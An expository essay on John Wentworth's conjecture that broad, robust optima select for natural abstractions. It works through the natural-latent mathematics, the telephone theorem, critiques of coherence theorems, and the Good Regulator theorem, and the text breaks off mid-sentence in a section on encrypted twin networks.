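# Selection theorems and natural abstractions: do broad minima and robust strategies determine what a learned system represents?

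## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Selection theorems are results about what internal structure or behaviour a selection process, such as evolution or machine-learning training, will favour in some class of environments. Natural abstractions are summaries of parts of the world that many different learners would converge on, because those summaries carry the information relevant to other parts of the world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), connected the two ideas in a May 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that systems produced by selection should show some combination of broad peaks in parameter space, robust circuits and robust strategies, and he expected that combination to select "heavily for natural abstractions". He also observed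 that an optimal strategy can encrypt all its inputs and decrypt all its outputs, with pure noise in between. So if minds and networks do end up with similar abstractions, something besides optimal performance must explain it.

### Training as a kind of selection

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with roughly random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of data. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest and makes that change. The version used in practice, stochastic gradient descent, estimates this change at each step from a small random batch of the data.

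We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible parameter settings, with training as a walk downhill. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. Wentworth refers to peaks because he has in mind a quantity that selection increases, such as fitness. In terms of loss, his broad peak is a broad minimum, a region where the loss stays low when the parameters change somewhat.

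A network computes many intermediate values between its input and its output. Those values, as a function of the input, are its representation. In ordinary training the loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't directly specify how the network should compute that output, which leaves open what determines the representation.

Wentworth describes both evolution and training as selection. Natural selection selects organisms for reproducing themselves, and stochastic gradient descent selects a system for its score on some objective. The word applies a little loosely to gradient descent, which repeatedly alters one network instead of discarding members of a population. But both processes move by small changes from their current state, and both respond to performance.

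### What a selection theorem is

The term "selection theorem" comes from Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, a research programme he posted in September 2021. He defines a selection theorem as a result about which agent type signatures a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments.

"Type signature" is a programming term for the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. A function that adds one to a number and a function that doubles it have the same signature, because both take a number and return a number. An agent's type signature includes what kind of thing its goal is and what kind of thing its world model is. The goal might be a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, or something more like a committee of several such functions. The world model might consist of probabilities, in which case the signature includes what they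 are probabilities of. Wentworth also includes how the components pass information to one another, and how the whole abstract description relates to the cells or circuits that implement it.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an explainer for newcomers, gives an example with two floor-cleaning robots. The first robot's world model is its current camera image, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, the robot acts as if it were in that room. The second keeps a model of its surroundings separate from its current camera image. When it is shown the same photograph, it concludes that something is blocking its view and moves to look around it. A designer who keeps the more reliable prototype each time will end up with robots like the second, even without specifying that they should have a memory.

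The usual example of an actual theorem is the family of coherence theorems, which concern an agent that accepts or refuses bets. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. The theorems show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. The link to selection is a separate assumption, outside the mathematics, that a selection process weeds out dominated strategies and so leaves agents that look like utility maximisers.

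The equivalence here is behavioural, so a coherence theorem does not imply that the agent contains a utility function. A table listing the right response to every bet would satisfy the theorem just as well. Even a flawless coherence theorem would therefore leave open what the agent represents.

Wentworth found one flaw in the theorems by applying them to financial markets. It is very hard to extract free money from a good market, so a market should count as undominated and have a utility function, but economists have shown that it need not have one. In his example from the AXRP interview, the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on how they got there, because traders who like Apple may have grown richer along one path and traders who like Google along another. The theorems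 rest on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on the path. Without it, according to *Selection Theorems*, the agent's goal becomes a set of utilities among which it never makes a wasteful trade, rather than a single utility.

This case shows that a selection theorem can depend heavily on a condition nobody thought to state. It also shows that optimality determines less than it seems to.

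Wentworth's definition allows a selection theorem to describe optima in general, only "broad" optima, most optima, or the optima that a particular kind of pressure produces. In October 2021 he wrote that most existing results dealt with plain optimality, and that he expected the important ones to come from characterising broad and robust optima. The 2022 statement applies that expectation to abstractions.

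### The conjecture in six premises

As Wentworth put it in the interview, the claim took a few sentences. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

1. Optimality leaves the internals open: systems that perform equally well can have very different representations.
2. Selection favours broad optima, where performance survives small changes to the parameters.
3. Selection favours robust optima, where performance survives small changes to the data or the environment.
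4. Broadness constrains representations.
5. Robustness constrains representations.
6. A representation that satisfies these constraints is made of natural abstractions.

Wentworth's own list had three items, the second of which was "robust circuits" (a circuit is a part of a network that does some identifiable job). He did not define that item separately, and he immediately went on to discuss a combination of two things, broadness and robustness, which are the two that the premises need.

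The first premise motivates the other five, which would be unnecessary if it were false. Those five form two arguments for the same conclusion, one from premises 2 and 4 and the other from 3 and 5, and both also need premise 6. Since Wentworth said "some combination", the failure of one argument would not refute the conjecture, which would then depend entirely on the other. The two arguments might also succeed only in combination, if broadness rules out some strange representations and robustness rules out the rest.

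Wentworth gave his reasons for premises 2 and 3 in October 2021. He argues for broadness on the grounds that a selection process has to find an optimum before it can keep it. Natural selection cannot reach a design, however fit, if every design a mutation or two away is unfit, and Wentworth thinks the same holds for gradient descent. This seems right, but it rules out only isolated optima and doesn't show that selection will settle on the broader of two optima within reach.

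Reachability may not depend mainly on breadth. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) argued that whether a local search finds a solution depends on the paths leading to it as well as on the size of the region around it. If a solution has 1,000 parts and none of them helps until all are in place, the search time is exponential in 1,000. If the solution can be assembled in pieces of 50 parts or fewer, each lowering the loss a little, the exponent is proportional to 50 instead. The commenter admitted to not having worked out the mathematics properly, but the point is a fair objection to a quick reading of premise 2.

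Wentworth expects selection to favor robust strategies because real selection processes use finite samples of the environment, one generation or one batch at a time. A strategy that relies on the accidents of one sample will do badly on the next, so sampling noise should push towards strategies that tolerate variation. Here too, the argument supports a narrower claim than the premise. He defines a robust optimum as one whose performance would not plummet after a small but permanent change in the environment, but repeated sampling from an unchanging environment does not directly select for strategies that would survive such a change. A strategy that tolerates sampling noise may or may not tolerate a permanent change, depending on the case.

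Wentworth had less support for premises 4 and 5. He gave some informal arguments that broad optima should be modular, meaning divided into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. He also pointed to simulations in which modular structure evolved when the goals varied in a modular way. But modularity describes the inside of a system, while abstraction, as he uses the word, mostly describes the world outside it. He told Filan that he keeps the two concepts separate on purpose. If they were the same by definition, it would be trivial that a selected system's insides reflect the abstractions in its environment, and he wants that to be a claim that could turn out false, as it could at premise 6.

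*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gets part of the way without it. The paper adopts the term "selection theorem" and proves that low average regret (a small shortfall from the best achievable performance) across structured families of prediction tasks selects for certain predictive structure and memory inside an agent. This is close to premise 5. However, the representations converge only up to invertible recoding, which is a reversible relabelling of internal states, such as encryption with a known key.

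### Why expect convergence, and what it would be good for

Wentworth's confidence that there is something to explain came from how people learn words. Babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. If an image is a million bits, which is roughly his figure, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner that initially treated all those sortings as equally likely would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to settle on one. Since babies need so few, they must start with, or quickly form, a strong prior about which groupings a word could refer to. Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions fill that role.

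The arithmetic shows that human learners restrict themselves enormously, but not that a different kind of learner would restrict itself in the same way, because a prior peculiar to human brains would explain the babies' learning equally well. A year earlier, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth had split his hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the information about a physical system that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The six premises are meant to supply a mechanism for convergence. In 2021 he wrote that he was not yet sure what the theorems about it should be.

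Wentworth wanted selection theorems for two practical purposes. One is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), he complained that much of this work has to be redone for each new network, and more of it for each new architecture. A theorem showing that many kinds of network learn natural abstractions would let researchers apply findings from one network to another. Suppose someone finds a circuit in one network that acts as some kind of filter. They would use the theorem to infer which feature of the environment selected for that circuit, and then to predict where a second network, trained on similar data, should have its counterpart.

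A reader of that post asked why one could not skip the theory and look for units in the second network that respond to the same inputs. Wentworth answered that single units may be the wrong thing to compare, since networks also store information in other forms, such as directions that span many units. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) argues more generally that researchers tend to pick something easy to measure and treat it as the network's natural unit of meaning, when the choice should depend on the network and the environment that trained it.

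The other purpose concerns human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum fields these are made of, so their values apply to abstract concepts in their own models of the world. A machine meant to act on those values needs the same concepts or a reliable translation of them. If a broad range of architectures learns these concepts anyway, the designer can get the translation by finding them inside the machine. If not, the designer faces the much larger space of every possible way to value arrangements of matter. Convergence would supply only the inputs to human values, leaving open which of those inputs people value and how much.

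Wentworth had not proved any of this, and did not claim to. His wording in the interview was "I expect", and the interpretability post, published a couple of weeks later, conceded that "We need the actual theorems". By the time of *The Plan − 2025 Update* he had several years of mathematics on the abstractions themselves, but he still described the question of how a trained network comes to represent the structure of its environment as wide open. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It compares abstractions to the body shape that sharks and dolphins share, which similar pressures produced in unrelated lineages. On that view, the convergence can be real and useful but still fail to hold when the architecture or the training pressure changes.

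## What a natural abstraction is and what it means to represent one

According to Premise 6, the representations that selection favours are made of natural abstractions. Testing this requires a definition that separates natural abstractions from other summaries. Wentworth's definition began with information that stays relevant over long distances, changed to information that many parts of a system share, and is now a pair of conditions on a probability distribution. Testing the premise also requires a way to tell when a network represents a natural abstraction, and the mathematics so far provides only a weak standard for this.

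### Information that travels

*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a long summary and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. Every hair on the cat moves in its own way, but noise swamps the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The effects of the cat's position and direction of movement do reach the mouse. The same is true for any other animal nearby, which is the basic reason to expect different learners to keep similar summaries.

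Wentworth gave the intuition a mathematical form in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. The original message is M₀ and the later versions are M₁, M₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the number of bits that Mₙ provides about M₀. Passing a message on cannot create information about the original, so this number can only fall or stay level. Because it also cannot go below zero, it must approach a limit, which means the later steps lose almost nothing. Over a long enough chain, any particular piece of information is either lost or passed on almost perfectly at each step.

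According to the rest of the theorem, two successive messages contain exactly the same information about M₀ only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and those functions carry all the information about M₀ in either message. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the length of the message comes close to satisfying one, since people garble the words but roughly keep the length. For a sealed box of gas, we can treat snapshots of all the molecules at successive times as the messages. Collisions soon scramble the positions and velocities, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, and these are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

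The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece and throws the first away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. No string exactly determines the lengths of the strings cut from it, but each generation adds less error to the average length than the one before, because there are more strings to average over. After any number of generations, the average still estimates the original length with a standard deviation of at most σ.

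A commenter on the post summarized the theorem in a deliberately uncharitable way: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, one only needs to keep the conditional distribution of M₀ given Mₙ, which is true by definition, and one cannot keep losing information forever. This is largely fair to what Wentworth proved, but he reads more into the theorem. He takes human concepts to be estimates of such constraints, and the useful ones in his examples are small, like a temperature. The theorem doesn't limit how large or complicated the surviving summary can be. Wentworth described the claim that low-dimensional summaries exist as "basically proven", and Jenner and colleagues objected, although he had added in the same passage that the dimension still had to be dealt with.

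They also objected to the infinite limit. The telephone theorem describes only the information that survives at infinite distance, but most of the concepts people use are relevant at some moderate distance and irrelevant beyond it. For example, the speed at which a gear turns matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it is lost in noise for an observer in another galaxy.

### Two conditions on a latent variable

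Information that survives many layers must be present in each of them, so we could recover it from any of several places. This lets us define a natural abstraction without using distances. Wentworth first defined redundant information as whatever information about a system's original state survives when its variables are redrawn one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others. He and David Lorell later settled on a simpler version, natural latents. Their post *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing until then.

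A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
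- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part is enough, alone, to determine Λ.

Λ must contain everything the two parts have in common (mediation) and nothing else (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, learning the exact state of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

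Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits, and *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* presents the whole theory in those terms. The error in mediation is the mutual information that remains between the parts once we know Λ. The error in redundancy is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the average number of bits that someone who has seen one part still needs to specify Λ.

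Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when there is a deterministic constraint between the parts and they are independent given its value. Take two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. Only a constant function of one bit always equals a function of the other, and a constant doesn't explain why they agree. If we use the constant anyway, the mediation error is about 0.53 bits. If we use the first bit as the latent, mediation is perfect but the redundancy error is about 0.47 bits, which is large for a system of two bits. Whether the parts of the actual world have better natural latents than this is an empirical question.

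### Two batches of coin flips

A coin has an unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The first 1,000 flips give X₁, and the next 1,000 give X₂. The batches are dependent, since 700 heads in the first makes a count near 700 likely in the second. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

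The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. When it is near one half, the share of heads in a batch estimates it with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. The two batches will therefore give similar estimates, but neither can determine the later decimal places. Redundancy as defined requires each batch to determine all of them, so we have to round the bias.

Suppose we record only which tenth of the range the bias falls in. By a rough calculation, someone who has seen one batch still has 0.3 bits of uncertainty about which tenth it is, on average, mostly because of coins whose bias is close to a boundary. Rounding also weakens mediation. If we know only that the bias is between 0.5 and 0.6, we can still learn from the first batch whether to expect 510 heads in the second or 590. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the rounded bias leaves a little under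 one bit of this unexplained. Narrower bands would mediate better but would be harder to determine from a single batch. The rounded bias is therefore an approximate natural latent, with noticeable errors at this scale.

The majority result, heads or tails, does very well on redundancy but fails mediation. Wentworth and Lorell, who call it the median, calculate that someone who has seen the second batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. Mediation fails because learning that both batches came out mostly heads doesn't tell you whether to expect 550 heads or 950, which leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits of information the batches share.

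The complete record of the first batch fails redundancy instead, because someone who had seen only the second batch would need about 700 more bits to write the record out. It satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about X₁.

### When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

The main theorem rests on a lemma that connects the two conditions. If Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, the proof starts from redundancy, which means that Λ′ equals both a function of X₁ and a function of X₂. Given Λ, the parts are independent, so those two functions are independent too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So given Λ, Λ′ can take only one value.

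The lemma tolerates approximation. If the mediation error of Λ is at most ε_med and the redundancy error of Λ′ is at most ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For the coin, let Λ be the exact bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch. The mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is at most 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Tracking the errors of the two batches separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median.

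Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned models of the same environment. Both models give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may otherwise have nothing in common. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. By the theorem, she has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

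One direction follows from the lemma, because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each one mediates. If Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not the reverse. Bob's could contain far more information, including every detail of X₁. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by an invertible recoding. If they are only approximately natural, each determines the other up to a small remaining entropy.

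This convergence result doesn't depend on what the agents are built from. But it requires Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, and the theorem doesn't show that a trained network contains such a variable. A model that predicts one half of a picture from the other must keep whatever the halves have in common, so it might plausibly contain one. A network that only sorts cats from dogs can ignore most of the dependence between the halves and still get every answer right, so we would need a reason to think it had learned a mediating latent before applying the theorem to it.

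Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for why a learned system might represent a natural latent. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should tend to compute it as an intermediate step. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, so a system whose reasoning must survive the loss of individual inputs should tend to track it. The second intuition is close to premise 5, that robustness constrains representations. It would need its own proof, which would have to state which losses the system must survive.

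A looser definition of a natural latent replaces redundancy with the requirement that, given either part, the other part adds nothing about Λ. The unrounded bias of the coin satisfies this to within about half a bit, roughly the information about the bias that a second batch adds to the first. Looser latents are easier to look for in data, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a looser natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error. They announced a proof in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. They posted a new proof in August 2026.

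### Three strengths of "the network represents it"

Suppose we have found a good natural latent in the environment and want to know whether a network represents it. "Represents" could mean at least three things. To compare them, imagine a network that has just read a batch of 1,000 coin flips and must retain the number of heads.

On the weakest reading, the information is present up to invertible recoding, meaning that someone who knew all the network's internal activity could work out the count using any kind of calculation. In the notation above, H(Λ | R) is close to zero, where R is the representation. A network that stores the count as ten binary digits and then encrypts them meets this standard, as does any encrypted twin of a network that meets it.

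On a stronger reading, a network represents the count only if the count can be read out linearly, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of the network's internal values gives it, and similar batches have representations that are close together. A network with one unit whose activity is proportional to the number of heads meets both conditions. Ordinary binary digits meet the first but not the second. They allow a linear read-out, with weights 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, but 511 and 512 differ in all ten digits, so two nearly identical batches can have representations as far apart as the code allows. A good encryption of the count would normally destroy both properties.

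On the remaining reading, a network represents the count only if it has a separate module for it, meaning an identifiable set of units that carries the count and little else, and through which the rest of the network uses the count. A researcher could then change the count inside the network without changing the network's information about, say, who flipped the coin. Linear read-out does not imply such a module, because the weighted sum may run over every unit, and the same units may carry many other quantities. A module does not imply linear read-out either, since it could encode the count in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

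The theorem about Alice and Bob supports only the weakest reading, because every quantity in it is an entropy or a mutual information, and these don't change under invertible recoding. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" to mean only that the conditional entropy is approximately zero. Jenner and colleagues made this their first criticism of the theory in 2023, and it applies equally to the 2025 theorem. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but it is practically impossible to read. When people say that two minds have the same concept, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and entropy and mutual information don't measure how hard translation is.

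The weakest reading also gives no way to divide the information into separate concepts. Any small patch of a gear reveals how fast the gear turns and how hot it is, and therefore any weighted combination of the two, such as three times the speed plus half the temperature, so all of these quantities are redundant. The gear's natural latent is all of this information together, up to recoding, and the definition gives no reason to divide it into speed and temperature rather than into other combinations. Jenner and colleagues treat the claim that such discrete pieces exist as a separate one, which none of the theorems supported. Anyone who wants one module per concept needs that claim as well as a theory of modules.

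### Agents that nearly agree

The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Two trained networks never agree exactly. Wentworth reported in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that small differences in predictions can lead to large differences in natural latents.

His counterexample uses a channel that carries a million bits. The input X₁ is a random string, and X₂ is the output. If the channel works, the output equals the input, and the string is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input, so the natural latent is empty. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that it is broken. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and gives the same probability that it works.

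The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about 50 bits in either direction. Each agent's preferred latent is natural for that agent with an error of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or less than a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. A larger channel and a smaller mixture can make the gap between the latents exponentially large compared with the gap between the distributions.

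Several commenters questioned whether this is a defect. Fifty bits of evidence is enough to overturn odds of about a thousand trillion to one, so Alice and Bob are nearly certain of opposite views of the channel, and it may be right for them to use different concepts. One commenter compared the case to a short scientific paper that decides between two theories of the brain. The paper contains few bits, but it should lead researchers to reorganise their whole picture of the subject. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep two separate hypotheses, each with its own latent, instead of computing a single latent for the mixture.

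These replies make the example less worrying for agents that have seen plenty of the same data, since they would probably not end up as far apart as Alice and Bob. But the example still shows that nearly equal losses don't guarantee that two networks' predictions are close enough for the theorem to apply, even approximately. A difference of 50 bits is tiny next to inputs of a million bits, so a comparison of total losses could easily miss it.

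One repair Wentworth suggested is to construct each agent's latent by redrawing each part of the system given the others. In the channel example, the latents that Alice and Bob get this way still differ in content by roughly a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the channel. He later added a general bound of this kind, which he called mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over the distributions that were mixed. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. The result helps when one latent already covers both cases, but Alice and Bob have no such latent.

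### Which parts, and relevant to what

A natural latent is defined relative to a particular division of the world into parts, and changing the division can change the latent or remove it. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If we describe the system by the two positions, the side is redundant information, because we can work it out from either position. Physicists often describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and according to the paper, that description no longer contains the redundant information.

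The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a way to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts separated in space or time, which seems reasonable for physical objects, since nearby things interact and distant things mostly don't. It is less clear what the parts should be for a network trained on text or on board game moves. The conjecture requires the network's representation to match abstractions in its environment, so a researcher who could choose the parts after looking inside the network would have considerable freedom to find a match.

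A related objection is that abstractions depend on the questions a learner has to answer. The mouse cares about where the cat is going, while a flea might care more about the cat's hairs. Sam Eisenstat's rival theory, condensation, gives such questions a more central place. *Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, explains that Shannon's information theory concerns how to encode information when you have to encode everything. Condensation also considers which stored information is needed in a particular situation. *Condensation and Relevance* compares this to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a particular purpose. On this view, two agents can expect to have the same concepts only if they organise their knowledge for sufficiently similar uses.

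According to Jenner and colleagues, Wentworth responds to this kind of objection by arguing that different agents mostly need to predict similar things, because little of what happens in one place has predictable effects elsewhere. The flea is an exception because it lives among the hairs. This reply is sensible for agents that act in the same world at roughly the same scale. It is less reassuring about a network with a narrow training objective, which may never face most of the questions that make an abstraction useful to people.

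### From the environment to the learner

The 2025 work addresses part of the 2023 critique. It replaces infinite distances with two finite parts and gives error bounds in bits, with full proofs. It does not resolve the objections about encoding and the choice of parts. One person who co-wrote the critique later said that a short comment exchange with Wentworth had revealed little actual disagreement, but that Wentworth's writing on the subject was still "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. Another reader thought the critique had overlooked the lack of contact with learning theory. This reader argued that if every mind is supposed to learn the same abstractions, someone should work out which abstractions can be learned, and how much data and computation that takes.

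Wentworth made a similar admission about his own work in December 2022, writing that his definitions of natural abstraction described features of the environment and mostly avoided explicitly mentioning minds. He hoped selection theorems would show that those features are useful to a wide variety of minds. A few months later, Jenner and colleagues found that no such theorem existed. The 2025 theorem does include agents, but it takes their latents as given and does not address how a process like gradient descent would produce them.

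## Why optimal performance does not settle what is inside

According to Premise 1, systems that perform equally well can have very different representations. Two older families of theorem seem to count against it, but neither constrains the form in which an agent represents information. Under the coherence theorems, an agent that wastes nothing has a utility function, but this constrains only what the agent does. Under the Good Regulator theorem, a controller that does its job as well as possible models whatever it controls, but even the best version of the theorem constrains only what information an agent keeps.

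### What coherence theorems conclude

People usually quote coherence theorems in the form given earlier, that an agent which avoids dominated strategies is equivalent to one that maximises expected utility. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't mention dominated strategies. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

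- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

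The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

EJT mainly disputes that an agent's preferences must be complete. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. If they valued the two equally, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg, so they have a gap in their preferences. The standard argument against gaps is that they cost money. The person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. EJT shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided its preferences are transitive and it can foresee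 the trades on offer.

The policy does require the agent to remember what it has turned down. Wentworth's 2021 catalogue, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, notes that coherence theorems often tacitly assume the agent has no internal state, so the two criticisms are compatible. EJT's objection seems correct as a reading of the theorems.

Even full agreement with the axioms would constrain only an agent's choices, not its internals. The same limit applies to the Kelly criterion, another result in Wentworth's catalogue, which directly concerns selection. Among traders who make a long series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth each time, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. For an even-money bet that wins 60 per cent of the time, this means staking a fifth of one's wealth. A trader who works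 this out with logarithms and one who only knows the rule "stake a fifth" will have the same growth rate, so selection for growth favours them equally.

### The Good Regulator theorem and its repair

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that regulation requires modelling, and that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), their paper has been cited over 1,700 times, and people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

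Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome, which depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. Suppose that in some state a regulator's actions sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could shift some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. It can always choose the same one of these actions in that state without raising the entropy, and its action is then a function of the state. Conant and Ashby count this function as a model.

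Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is very permissive. A regulator that copies the state to its output counts as a model, however complicated the state is. So does a regulator that does the same thing in every state, since a constant is also a function. A commenter on Wentworth's later repair of the theorem imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless someone intervenes, and where intervention works only some of the time. A regulator that does nothing gets the same outcome every day, so it minimises entropy and qualifies as a good regulator with a model of the city. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means keeping the outcome regular, as Conant and Ashby state. This answers the objection to the word "good", but the regulator that does nothing still counts as a model.

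The proof also gives the regulator direct access to S, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, because they vary their actions without affecting the outcome. They exclude these as unnecessarily complex, so the theorem requires simplicity as well as optimality. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models. On his account, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

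Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had computed the posterior P[S | X], the probabilities of the possible states given X, and discarded X. This result still concerns behaviour, so to get one about internal structure, he has the information arrive in two stages. The regulator sees X and keeps a summary M(X), then sees a second input Y, which determines its task, and then acts.

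Wentworth assumes that the regulator's decisions are optimal and that M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough: whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, the best strategy differs for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P[S | X = x] = P[S | X = x′].

The proof first shows that a regulator must distinguish inputs that lead to different posteriors. At least one task calls for different strategies for those inputs, so a regulator that merged them would sometimes act badly. Inputs that lead to the same posterior call for the same strategy in every task, so storing a distinction between them would be useless.

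We can apply this to the coin with an unknown bias from the previous section. Let X be 1,000 flips, S the result of the next flip, and Y the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if that flip comes up heads. After h heads, the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/1,002, so the regulator should buy whenever the ticket costs less than that many dollars. For any two values of h, some price lies between the two chances, so M must distinguish all 1,001 possible counts. The order of the flips never affects a purchase, so M must leave it out. That reduces 1,000 binary digits to about 10 bits. If the ticket always cost 50 cents, one bit would be enough.

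This result does constrain what is inside the regulator, but it depends on a penalty on storage as well as on performance. A regulator that remembered all 1,000 flips would buy the same tickets. The regulator can also store the count in any code, and Wentworth says that the encoding of the posterior remains free. His catalogue, published later that year, describes the result as "an explicit Bayesian world model" inside the system. That is more than he proved if "explicit" means that someone could read the model. In the comments on the repair, he called it a side project and said he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

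### Building an encrypted twin

Wentworth only described an encrypted strategy in passing in the AXRP interview, but a simple version is easy to construct. Take a network with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix. The first layer turns the input x into the representation W₁x, and the second turns this into the output W₂W₁x. Choose any invertible matrix G, and replace the layers with GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹. The representation is now GW₁x, and the output is

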